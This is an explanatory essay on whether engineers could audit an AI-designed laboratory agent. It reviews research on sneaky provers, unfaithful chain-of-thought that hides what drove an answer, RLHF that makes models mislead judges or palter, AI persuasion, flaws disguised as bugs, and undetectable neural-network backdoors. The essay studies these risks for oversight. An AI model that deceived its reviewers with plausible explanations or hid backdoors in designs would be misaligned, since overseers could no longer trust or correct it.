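The method worked only within a certain range of model sizes, and behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. Asked for a man's age, one prover wrote several sentences about defining useful concepts and then gave an answer in dollars. When the two models were the same size, the prover was strong but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say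 that poor tuning may explain some of this, but they suspect that a verifier can also be too weak to check the work.

This could be a serious problem for the holder. Nobody knows how to place an engineer on a scale of computing power, and the gap between the oracle and the engineers may be larger than any in this experiment.

The training also depends on an answer key, which the holder doesn't have for laboratory agents. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they trained it this way until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then trained a new verifier on its solutions. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but the human judges' accuracy didn't improve significantly in the pilot. An oracle trained only to win the engineers' approval could also learn to produce convincing but flawed designs.

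### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried the division of labour that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work in a form that a smaller verifier could check, and had to keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator tried to write convincing proofs of wrong answers, and it received the right answer so that it could avoid it.

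The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

Translation lost about one problem out of 1,024. The last row is Kim and Lee's own version of the older method, and its tax of almost 35 points is much larger than in the original experiment. A second possible reason, they suggest, is that their single model had to write its proof straight away. This may account for some of the 35 points, and a fairer comparison would give the model space to work through the problem before writing the proof.

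The accuracy figures don't establish that the translator improved legibility without losing accuracy, because a translator that copied the solver's text unchanged would also score 57.0%. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people to measure how much clearer the translations were. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the translator. When they tried one with half a billion, they saw little improvement in legibility.

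Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and the answers matched 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfully explaining the solver's reasoning, because the translator may reach the same answer by reasoning the solver didn't use. That does no harm in school mathematics, where the validity of a derivation doesn't depend on who produced it.

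A translator could do harm in the laboratory. Suppose one supplied a respectable scientific argument for each choice made by the network that learned to favour the best scientist's instrument. The engineers could check every argument and find nothing wrong, but the network would still favour the instrument, and sooner or later it would pick an experiment for which no good argument exists.

The translator also has to keep the solver's answers when they are wrong, as 43% were in this experiment. If it were rewarded for making every answer convincing, it would learn to defend wrong answers as well as right ones. Kim and Lee avoid this by penalising the translator when it makes a wrong answer convincing, which requires knowing during training which answers are wrong.

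The holder could use the same division of labour more safely by having the oracle translate the design itself instead of a justification for it. The oracle would work out, in any way it liked, how to run the laboratory, and then write a readable program to do it. The engineers would build only that program, so it wouldn't matter if the oracle had reasoned differently from the program. The capability lost to legibility would then depend on how well a readable program can perform, and results on school mathematics are little evidence about that.

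### Reading the network itself

Some parts of the laboratory agent will probably have to be neural networks, so we need to know whether networks can be made readable and how much capability is lost in doing so. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make transformers readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and in an ordinary one almost every weight has some effect. After each training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so a person studying a neuron had only a few connections to trace.

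The researchers trained the networks on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests, each with two possible continuations. In one, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each test, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its error at a fixed low level. The part that remains is called a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its test, which is good evidence that the network used it.

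The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later component copies the type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, and each took one researcher about a day.

One of these examinations found a flaw. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the network averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average, so the network would close a nested list with one bracket when it needed two. They tested this, and the network made that mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. The holder wants an audit to do the same, predicting a failure from the mechanism and then confirming it.

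The sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as ordinary networks of equal ability, and more to run as well. For a network of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of surviving weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, so the best available combinations of ability and readability improve with size. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce some of the extra computing power, but they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

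*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, also reports that larger sparse networks offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. But training them still takes far more computing power, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. The thirty-billion-parameter model that would take 950 years to read aloud has about a thousand times as many weights.

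A small circuit for one task also leaves most of the network unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at surviving weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then tested the rule on new text, and counted it as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

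In two sparse networks, 15% and 9.6% of the surviving weights had descriptions that reliably passed. In two ordinary networks, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training therefore makes a big difference, but even in the better network about six in seven surviving weights had no reliable description. Some of those may have simple roles that the rules couldn't express, because the rules could refer only to nearby text. The successful descriptions also identify when a weight matters but not what it computes. An engineer could learn that a weight affects orders for solvents without learning whether it makes the agent order more or less.

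Other methods for making networks readable have reduced capability less. Barez and colleagues describe a training method that limits attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a text. After this training, each part of the mechanism attends to only a few words, which makes it easier to follow, and the model performs almost as well as before. Engineers can apply the method to a finished model, but it does little to make the rest of the network readable.

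An earlier attempt shows why low measured costs can be misleading. It changed the neurons so that a strong response from one would suppress the others, with the aim of making each neuron stand for a single concept. More neurons did, but the network also packed many other concepts into the faint responses that remained, and a later step amplified those responses again. The part that people inspected had become clearer partly because the complexity had moved elsewhere.

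### A model that reports its concepts

The strongest claim that a model can be made legible with little loss of capability comes from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra layer just before its output. The company assembled a list of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, and trained an automatic labeller to mark where they occur in over a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. During training, the language model learns to pass its predictions through these concepts. A user can then calculate how much each concept contributed to any word the model produces, and can increase or reduce a concept's influence.

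Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer for each of two ways of generating text, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer caused a small performance penalty that stayed fixed as the models scaled. With scale, the concepts also became more useful, and a larger share of each prediction passed through them.

If this holds for much larger models, it is very good news for the holder, because a fixed penalty matters less as models improve. However, Madsen and colleagues describe the offset as a shift in the exponents for compute-optimal training. Those exponents usually describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data, and a shift in them might reduce capability very little. But if the exponent that governs a model's error shifted by even 0.01, the gap in error would widen by about 7% with every thousandfold increase in computing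 power.

The company also trained Steerling-8B, a full-sized model with eight billion parameters. Its average score on standard tests is within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This shows that an interpretable model can be useful, but the gap could be larger or smaller than the capability lost to the concept layer, because the models differ in computing power and training data. The controlled comparison is better evidence, though Guide Labs has an obvious interest in finding a small loss.

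Steerling-8B loses much less capability to legibility than a weight-sparse network does, largely because less of it is readable. The concept layer holds only 4% of the parameters. A large transformer beneath it, which nobody can read, determines which concepts apply. In the laboratory, engineers using such a model might see that the concept "reliable supplier" contributed heavily to a purchase, but they couldn't see why the model had applied that concept. Part of each prediction also bypasses the named concepts.

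The concept reports also come with each output. People could use them to supervise an agent at work, and the engineers could study them beforehand in a simulation. But the engineers would see only the cases they had thought to simulate, so the reports wouldn't make the design legible in the sense the holder needs.

### Teaching the reader

All of these methods change the AI system to suit the reader. The holder could also train the reader, which does not reduce the system's capability. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, and illustrated each one with chess positions and their solutions. They tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, on such positions, and all four did better after a learning phase.

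The only sacrifice was the players' time, and AlphaZero stayed as strong as before. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes the study among the relatively few pieces of interpretability research that have led to a specific, tested use. The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it preliminary. With only four players, some of the improvement might have come from practice with that type of puzzle.

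The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, so the study tells us little about what ordinary strong players could learn. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters could explain AlphaZero's play as a whole. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that to be difficult. The researchers studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. People might still be able to learn the unfamiliar ideas in those layers, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's.

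Suppose the oracle's design depends on 200 unfamiliar concepts and an engineer needs a day to learn each one. The team of six has about 375 working days in its three months. If the engineers divided the concepts among themselves, learning them would take 200 days and leave 175 for the audit, but a flaw might depend on two concepts that different people had learned. If everyone learned every concept, they would need 1,200 days, more than three times what they have.

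### From these experiments to the holder's agent

Apart from the two chess networks, none of these systems was close to superhuman. The mathematics problems were for schoolchildren, and the sparse networks were tested on choosing between two answers. Orgad and colleagues similarly complain that much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, so the results may not transfer to realistic use.

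The experiments also gave different results on how the capability loss changes as systems improve. Sparse networks offered a better trade-off between capability and legibility at larger sizes, and the loss at Guide Labs stayed fixed, but checkability training failed when the prover was too far ahead of the verifier. The first two results come from making the system larger, and the third from widening the gap between the system and its checker. The holder faces both changes, since a more capable oracle is also further ahead of the engineers.

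None of these studies measured how much capability a whole agent, which makes long series of decisions, loses by being readable. Suppose an unreadable agent gets 99.9% of its decisions right and a readable one 99.8%. The chance of making 1,000 decisions in a row without a mistake is about 37% for the first and 14% for the second. This difference matters a lot if one bad order can ruin a year's work. It hardly matters if the laboratory can return the wrong goods the next day, and the readable agent may soon be the better one because people can find the cause of its mistakes and fix it.

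In the two mathematics experiments, the researchers told a system to try to mislead, knew the correct answers, and could retrain the verifier after every successful trick. A holder who suspects the oracle has none of these advantages, so the safest response is to become stricter. The engineers might refuse any design containing a number they can't derive themselves, and so reject many good designs along with the bad ones. Requiring legibility would then also lose the capability of those good designs, and none of the experiments measured that loss.

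The holder could try to measure the tax directly by asking the oracle for its best readable agent and its best unrestricted one, then running both in a simulated laboratory cut off from real suppliers. The difference in output would estimate the tax for this job, but the estimate would be fair only if the oracle did its best on both. An oracle trying to get the holder to drop the condition could supply a poor readable agent, and the engineers might be unable to tell that a better one existed.

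## Would the oracle's explanation be faithful or only persuasive?

The six engineers will want the oracle to explain some parts of any design it supplies. They might ask why the laboratory agent reorders a solvent at 37 litres, or why urgent orders go through a separate function. The oracle could probably predict better than the engineers themselves which answers they would believe.

### How a request for reasons can go wrong

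Karnofsky's imaginary program ends with a line that reports the best action to the user. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky objects that nobody has said how that line would work. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue advises a player to move a pawn, and the player asks why. The complete answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, with a score at the end of each branch. That answer is faithful but useless to the player. An answer short enough to be useful must omit nearly all of the tree, and something has to choose what to omit.

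Yudkowsky's other example is an oracle that supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. In that example, people couldn't verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. This example seems weaker, because a laboratory could make the protein and measure its shape without knowing why it folds that way. The engineers can sometimes test a design in the same way, by running it.

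Yudkowsky expects that after taking a dozen answers on faith, people would add to the oracle's goal that the plan should be understandable, and that other things would then go wrong. He borrows a case from a reader called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle replies that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this forecast is 99.999% reliable. The patient understands every word of the answer and then ends his own life, as the oracle predicted he would. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

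Changing the goal creates a different problem. If the oracle gets credit for a good outcome rather than for accurate predictions, it may tell the patient a falsehood that leads him to do what the oracle counts as good. If it gets credit for his happiness, it has a reason to talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any one of these failures is certain. The example also assumes an oracle that searches for whatever satisfies its literal instructions, and today's language models would not normally answer a patient like this. But it shows that people can understand a report completely and still be worse off for having read it.

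Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote *Thinking Inside the Box*, made the more general argument in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A dangerous plan would appear on the oracle's list as a series of payments, emails and typed commands rather than as "kill all humans", so people would depend on the oracle's summary to learn what the plan does. The oracle therefore needs a rule for what makes a summary good, and Armstrong argues that a misleading summary can satisfy the obvious rules. For example, if the rule is that people in the future would agree the summary was good, a plan to take over the world and rewire people's minds until they agree would satisfy it.

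A rule that doesn't depend on human reactions has a different weakness, because the oracle can sacrifice anything the rule omits. If the engineers ask for a summary of cost, speed and contamination risk, a design could look excellent in that summary even though it ties the laboratory permanently to one supplier.

Armstrong adds that people can't improve the rule by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could practise on small problems that they understand, but accuracy on those wouldn't guarantee accuracy on large ones. That leaves spot-checks, which he doesn't consider much of a security measure. A commenter replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque AI, and that people can follow the reasoning of many existing systems. Armstrong's argument seems strongest where people have only the summary, whereas the engineers also have the design.

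### Selecting for approval

In both the patient's case and Armstrong's, the oracle picks an answer for the reaction it will produce, and a false answer may produce that reaction as well as a true one. Suppose the oracle could write 1,000 explanations of one function, of which 10 are accurate and 990 are wrong in some important way. Skilled engineers would accept nine of the accurate ones and only 5% of the wrong ones, or about 50. If the oracle selects only for acceptance and picks at random from these 59, the engineers receive a wrong one about 85% of the time.

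These numbers are invented, but there are always far more ways to describe a function wrongly than correctly. If the engineers checked more carefully and accepted only one in a thousand of the false explanations, the 85% would fall to about 10%. The risk would be higher if the oracle chose the most convincing explanation instead of picking at random, since the truth about a function is often dull and complicated.

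None of this requires a hostile oracle, since training on evaluators' approval selects in the same way.

### Do language models report what drives their answers?

Nobody can test a superhuman oracle yet, but researchers have tested whether language models report the real causes of their answers. Many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives four conditions for treating such a passage as a faithful explanation. Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer should really depend on the steps, and the steps should include every important cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though the paper applies this condition more loosely, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

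An early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models example questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. Their written reasoning did not mention the pattern and instead argued in detail for whichever option they picked.

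In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the question and looked at cases where the hint affected the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In a related example, researchers told a model that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had worked backward from the 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

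A model can give a false account of how it reached an answer without any motive to mislead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of its network retrieves something like a memorised sum for two numbers of about that size, while another part does the addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It presumably learned to add and to describe addition from different material.

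The percentages depend on the test. Chua and Evans also used hints and found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Chen's study, presumably because the two teams used different hints and questions. A holder who read only one of these studies could have too much or too little confidence in a model's explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that the hint test measures the wrong thing. A written explanation has to compress a huge computation, so a missing hint may only mean that the explanation is incomplete. They told small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or placed a hint in the question's metadata. By the usual test, at least 80% of the resulting explanations were unfaithful. But when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, so the reasoning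 had influenced it. When they had the models answer each question many times, one model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. The extra attempts hardly raised that share for hints in the metadata.

This is a fair correction to the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it is less reassuring for an audit. If the agent chooses a supplier because of its name and its explanation mentions only price and delivery time, the engineers don't learn what they most needed to know, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. They can at least use the experiment's method and ask the agent to explain the same choice many times, because a later answer may include a cause that the first left out.

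Readers may not recognise the important step in a model's reasoning even when it is written out. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and had it finish the problem 50 times from there. They counted a step as important if it changed how often the model reached its final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect, but the second, which looks much the same, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a wrong sign in the position of one point.

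Fewer than one step in 50 mattered this much in the model they studied most closely. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text. Without training for this task, the best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped a lot on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct solutions the trained models still reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score. These were fairly small models solving mathematics problems, and the oracle's explanations might be better organised. Still, an engineer who understands every sentence of an explanation may not know which sentence the result depends on.

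Researchers often trust a model's written reasoning without checking it. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of a model's computation. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, then paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and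 ten for each program.

After the models were trained, judges approved more of their answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. On stories, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the reward and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests that judges tended to try. These models had no instructions to mislead, unlike the sneaky prover in the school mathematics experiment.

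The experiment had serious problems, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that supplied the rewards didn't see the story. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. Chandna's team repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

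The correction greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but it may be less reassuring for the holder, whose engineers resemble the judge who never saw the story. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the source of its rewards had enough information, so the model could only learn to sound right. In the corrected experiment, both had enough, and being right was the easiest way to earn the reward. Neither experiment covers the holder's situation, in which the oracle has the necessary information and the engineers don't.

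*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a subtler effect of the same kind of training. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering also became more common. Paltering means using true statements to give a false impression. It is particularly dangerous in an audit because fact-checking every sentence doesn't catch it. For example, "The agent completed every contamination check in the simulation" might be true but misleading if only four experiments in the simulation needed one.

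### How persuasive AI has become

A false explanation would do little harm if the engineers could easily resist it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people resist persuasion by AI, using 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

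Forty-three of the debaters practised against the AI, saw what it would have written in their place, and then debated it again. They still lost by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. People were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's feeling that the persuader had lied was 0.05.

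Engineers auditing the design would have some advantages over the people in these conversations. They have three months rather than 14 minutes, and a claim about code is easier to check than a political argument. The AI's advantage was also slightly smaller with people who already knew more about the topic. But the oracle would be far more capable than any system in the study. The effect on political opinions had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but by then the engineers would already have approved the design.

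The holder could limit the length of the explanation, perhaps to 50 words for each function, and require every claim to be tied to a line of code. This would remove much of the advantage the AI gets from saying more, and make its claims easier to check. A short explanation could still mislead, since the limited AI was about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater.

### Testing an explanation against the design

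Most of the evidence on unfaithful reasoning concerns a model's account of how it reached its own answer. To check such an account, researchers have to look inside the model or infer its workings from many answers. When a model explains a design, however, engineers can compare the explanation with the design itself.

Suppose the oracle says the agent reorders solvent at 37 litres because the laboratory uses 3 litres a day, delivery takes nine days, and the agent keeps 10 litres in reserve (3 × 9 + 10 = 37). The people checking the design may never learn whether the oracle chose 37 for this reason, but they hardly need to. If the oracle claims that the code calculates the reorder level from those figures, they can test the claim by changing the delivery time to 12 days. The explanation is false if the level stays at 37 instead of rising to 46.

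If the code contains only the number 37, the engineers could replace it with the formula from the oracle's explanation. The explanation would then be true because they had built it into the agent. This is probably the best use of an explanation wherever it works. It can't work for a network with billions of weights unless the explanation is good enough to replace the network.

Another test is to predict what the agent will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it on 18 language models. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

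gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Every model's explanations helped predict its next answer, with gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong.

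In one example, a car must either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which its explanation gave readers no reason to expect.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and AI judges predict its answers to altered questions. The weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points and the stronger one about 15, largely because the stronger judge was already better at predicting without explanations. The gain also depended on how the questions were altered, so a designer who chose the test questions could make a poor explanation look useful.

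For the laboratory agent, one engineer could read only the explanation and predict what the agent will do with a set of orders that the other five have chosen. The team would then run the agent on those orders in a simulation and check the predictions. If the agent approves 95% of orders, someone who always predicts approval will be right 95% of the time, so by the formula, a score of 97% means the explanation has provided only 40% of the possible improvement. The engineers should also run tests that change only details the explanation treats as irrelevant, as in the car example. If the agent supposedly picks the cheapest approved supplier, swapping two suppliers' names but not their prices should not change the price it pays.

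The engineers can also remove parts that the oracle describes as unused. If the agent's behaviour changes, the description was wrong. If nothing changes, they have a shorter design to audit, and they have also removed any harmful behaviour that depended on the missing part. The main risk is deleting something that matters only in an emergency, such as the code that responds to a failed freezer, so they should simulate emergencies before deciding that a part is unused.

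Removal is harder to interpret in a neural network. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144. Barez and colleagues attribute results like this partly to redundant routes, where one part of a network takes over when another is blocked. A network can therefore behave the same without a part that it normally uses. Its behaviour may also change when an unused part is removed, because the edit produces something too unlike the network's usual input.

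*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes questioning a model while changing its internal workings. If the laboratory agent contained a language model, the engineers could weaken some of its connections and ask it to explain what had changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it hadn't chosen. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested this in an experiment, and they accept that such conversations may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model and that methods which inspect the network directly may suit high-stakes uses better. Built-in reports like Guide Labs' attributions would give the engineers something to compare with the model's own words.

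### What these tests would miss

Prediction tests are poor at finding rare exceptions. If an explanation is wrong for one order in 1,000, a test on 3,000 randomly chosen orders has about a 5% chance of missing the error. If it is wrong for one order in a million, the engineers would need to test about three million orders for the same confidence. Most laboratories will never place that many orders, but a single exception could still empty the account.

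An explanation can also pass every test without covering the whole design. In ordinary code, the engineers can mark each line the explanation covers and ask about the rest. A network has no lines to mark, so the engineers may get a good account of how it ranks suppliers but learn nothing about what it does when a supplier goes bankrupt.

A faithful explanation may describe a bad rule. The oracle might truthfully report that the agent skips the second contamination check whenever two scientists have signed for the sample. The engineers could then predict exactly when the agent would skip the check, but they would need to know enough about contamination to see that signatures don't prevent it.

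The order in which the engineers read the design and the oracle's explanation also matters. If all six start with the explanation, they may all look for mistakes in the same places. Three of them could instead read the design first and write down what they think each part does. Where their notes disagree with the explanation, the team can run the code to find out which is right. Reading without the explanation is slow, so on a long design they might do this only for the parts that can spend money or skip a check.

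## Can a flaw be hidden in a design that looks legible?

Even if the engineers ignore the oracle's explanation and read every line of the design, they could still approve a bad agent, because a capable designer can make a flaw look like sound work. Their chance of catching the flaw depends a good deal on whether it is in the code, the trained weights or the training data.

### Code that passes review

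In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers had about three months to solve a simple data-processing problem in the programming language C. Their code had to be "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" and still do something malicious, such as miscount votes or skim money from transactions.

The 2015 Underhanded C Contest used a problem from nuclear disarmament. Entrants wrote software that one country could use to check another's objects for fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reported more than 40 entries, all of high quality. Åkesson writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that his winning entry had to pass a code review, and that if somebody did find the covert behaviour, it should be possible to explain it away as a bug.

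A reader of the constructability proposal concluded from the contest that if a malicious flaw can look just like an innocent mistake, engineers can be sure of excluding malice only by excluding every bug. Suppose the code that adds up the laboratory's monthly spending leaves out orders placed in the last minute of the month. This could be a tired programmer's mistake or the work of an oracle that wants the agent to exceed its limit. The engineers can fix the bug without knowing which it was, but the difference matters because a deliberate flaw is probably not the only one. An elementary mistake is suspicious in itself when it comes from a system far better than any programmer, though the holder may not know how careful the oracle usually is.

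Adding reviewers helps less against a flaw chosen to be hard to notice than against an ordinary defect. If the six engineers worked independently and each had a 55% chance of noticing an ordinary defect, roughly the usual rate for one reviewer, all six would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the oracle picked a flaw that each engineer had only a 10% chance of noticing, all six would miss it 53% of the time.

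The contest doesn't measure how often reviewers fail, since the judges knew that every entry was rigged. C also makes flaws unusually easy to hide, because it lets a program overwrite parts of its own memory. A stricter language would rule out many of the tricks. On the other hand, the entrants were human programmers competing for a small prize.

### Weights that pass every feasible test

With trained weights, the engineers can be provably worse off. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger known to whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank can easily test the network's accuracy on past applications. But the company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application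 approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. In the laboratory, a supplier with such a key could always win the order by changing its quotation by a few cents.

The first of the paper's two main results concerns an auditor who can run the network but can't look inside. For any classifier, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored version such that no efficient program without the backdoor key can find even one input on which the two versions differ, so in practice the auditor can't detect the backdoor by testing. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet security also relies on.

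The second result gives the auditor everything, including the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Let *h* be an honestly trained network, *h*′ a backdoored one, and *T* any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Then:

| Pr[*T*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1] | is negligible

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size, so an auditor who runs the test on a suspect network learns essentially nothing. This result assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have studied these problems for years.

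The second result covers only two simple kinds of model: an older method called random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution. An ordinary pre-trained model's weights don't come from such a distribution, and its signals pass through many layers. Other researchers have extended the result to arbitrary networks using a very general form of obfuscation, but that remains impractical.

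*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closer to modern systems, with a theorem that covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be random, stay fixed and compress the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Honest and backdoored networks then have almost the same statistical distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly tell whether a given network had been trained honestly or with a backdoor.

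The backdoor from Bogdanov and colleagues makes the network treat two very different inputs as nearly identical, so someone with the key might get a contaminated sample past a network that screens for contamination. Honest networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can feasibly find them. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where they are, and inspecting the network can't reveal what its trainer knows. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without any key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the backdoor provides.

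No theorem yet shows that a backdoor in an ordinary trained language model can be undetectable. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports backdoors in modern image networks that withstood defences based on examining the weights, but it does not fully prove that they are undetectable. Such a proof would probably require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which is an open problem. The engineers might therefore detect a backdoor in a large network, but they have no good reason to rely on doing so.

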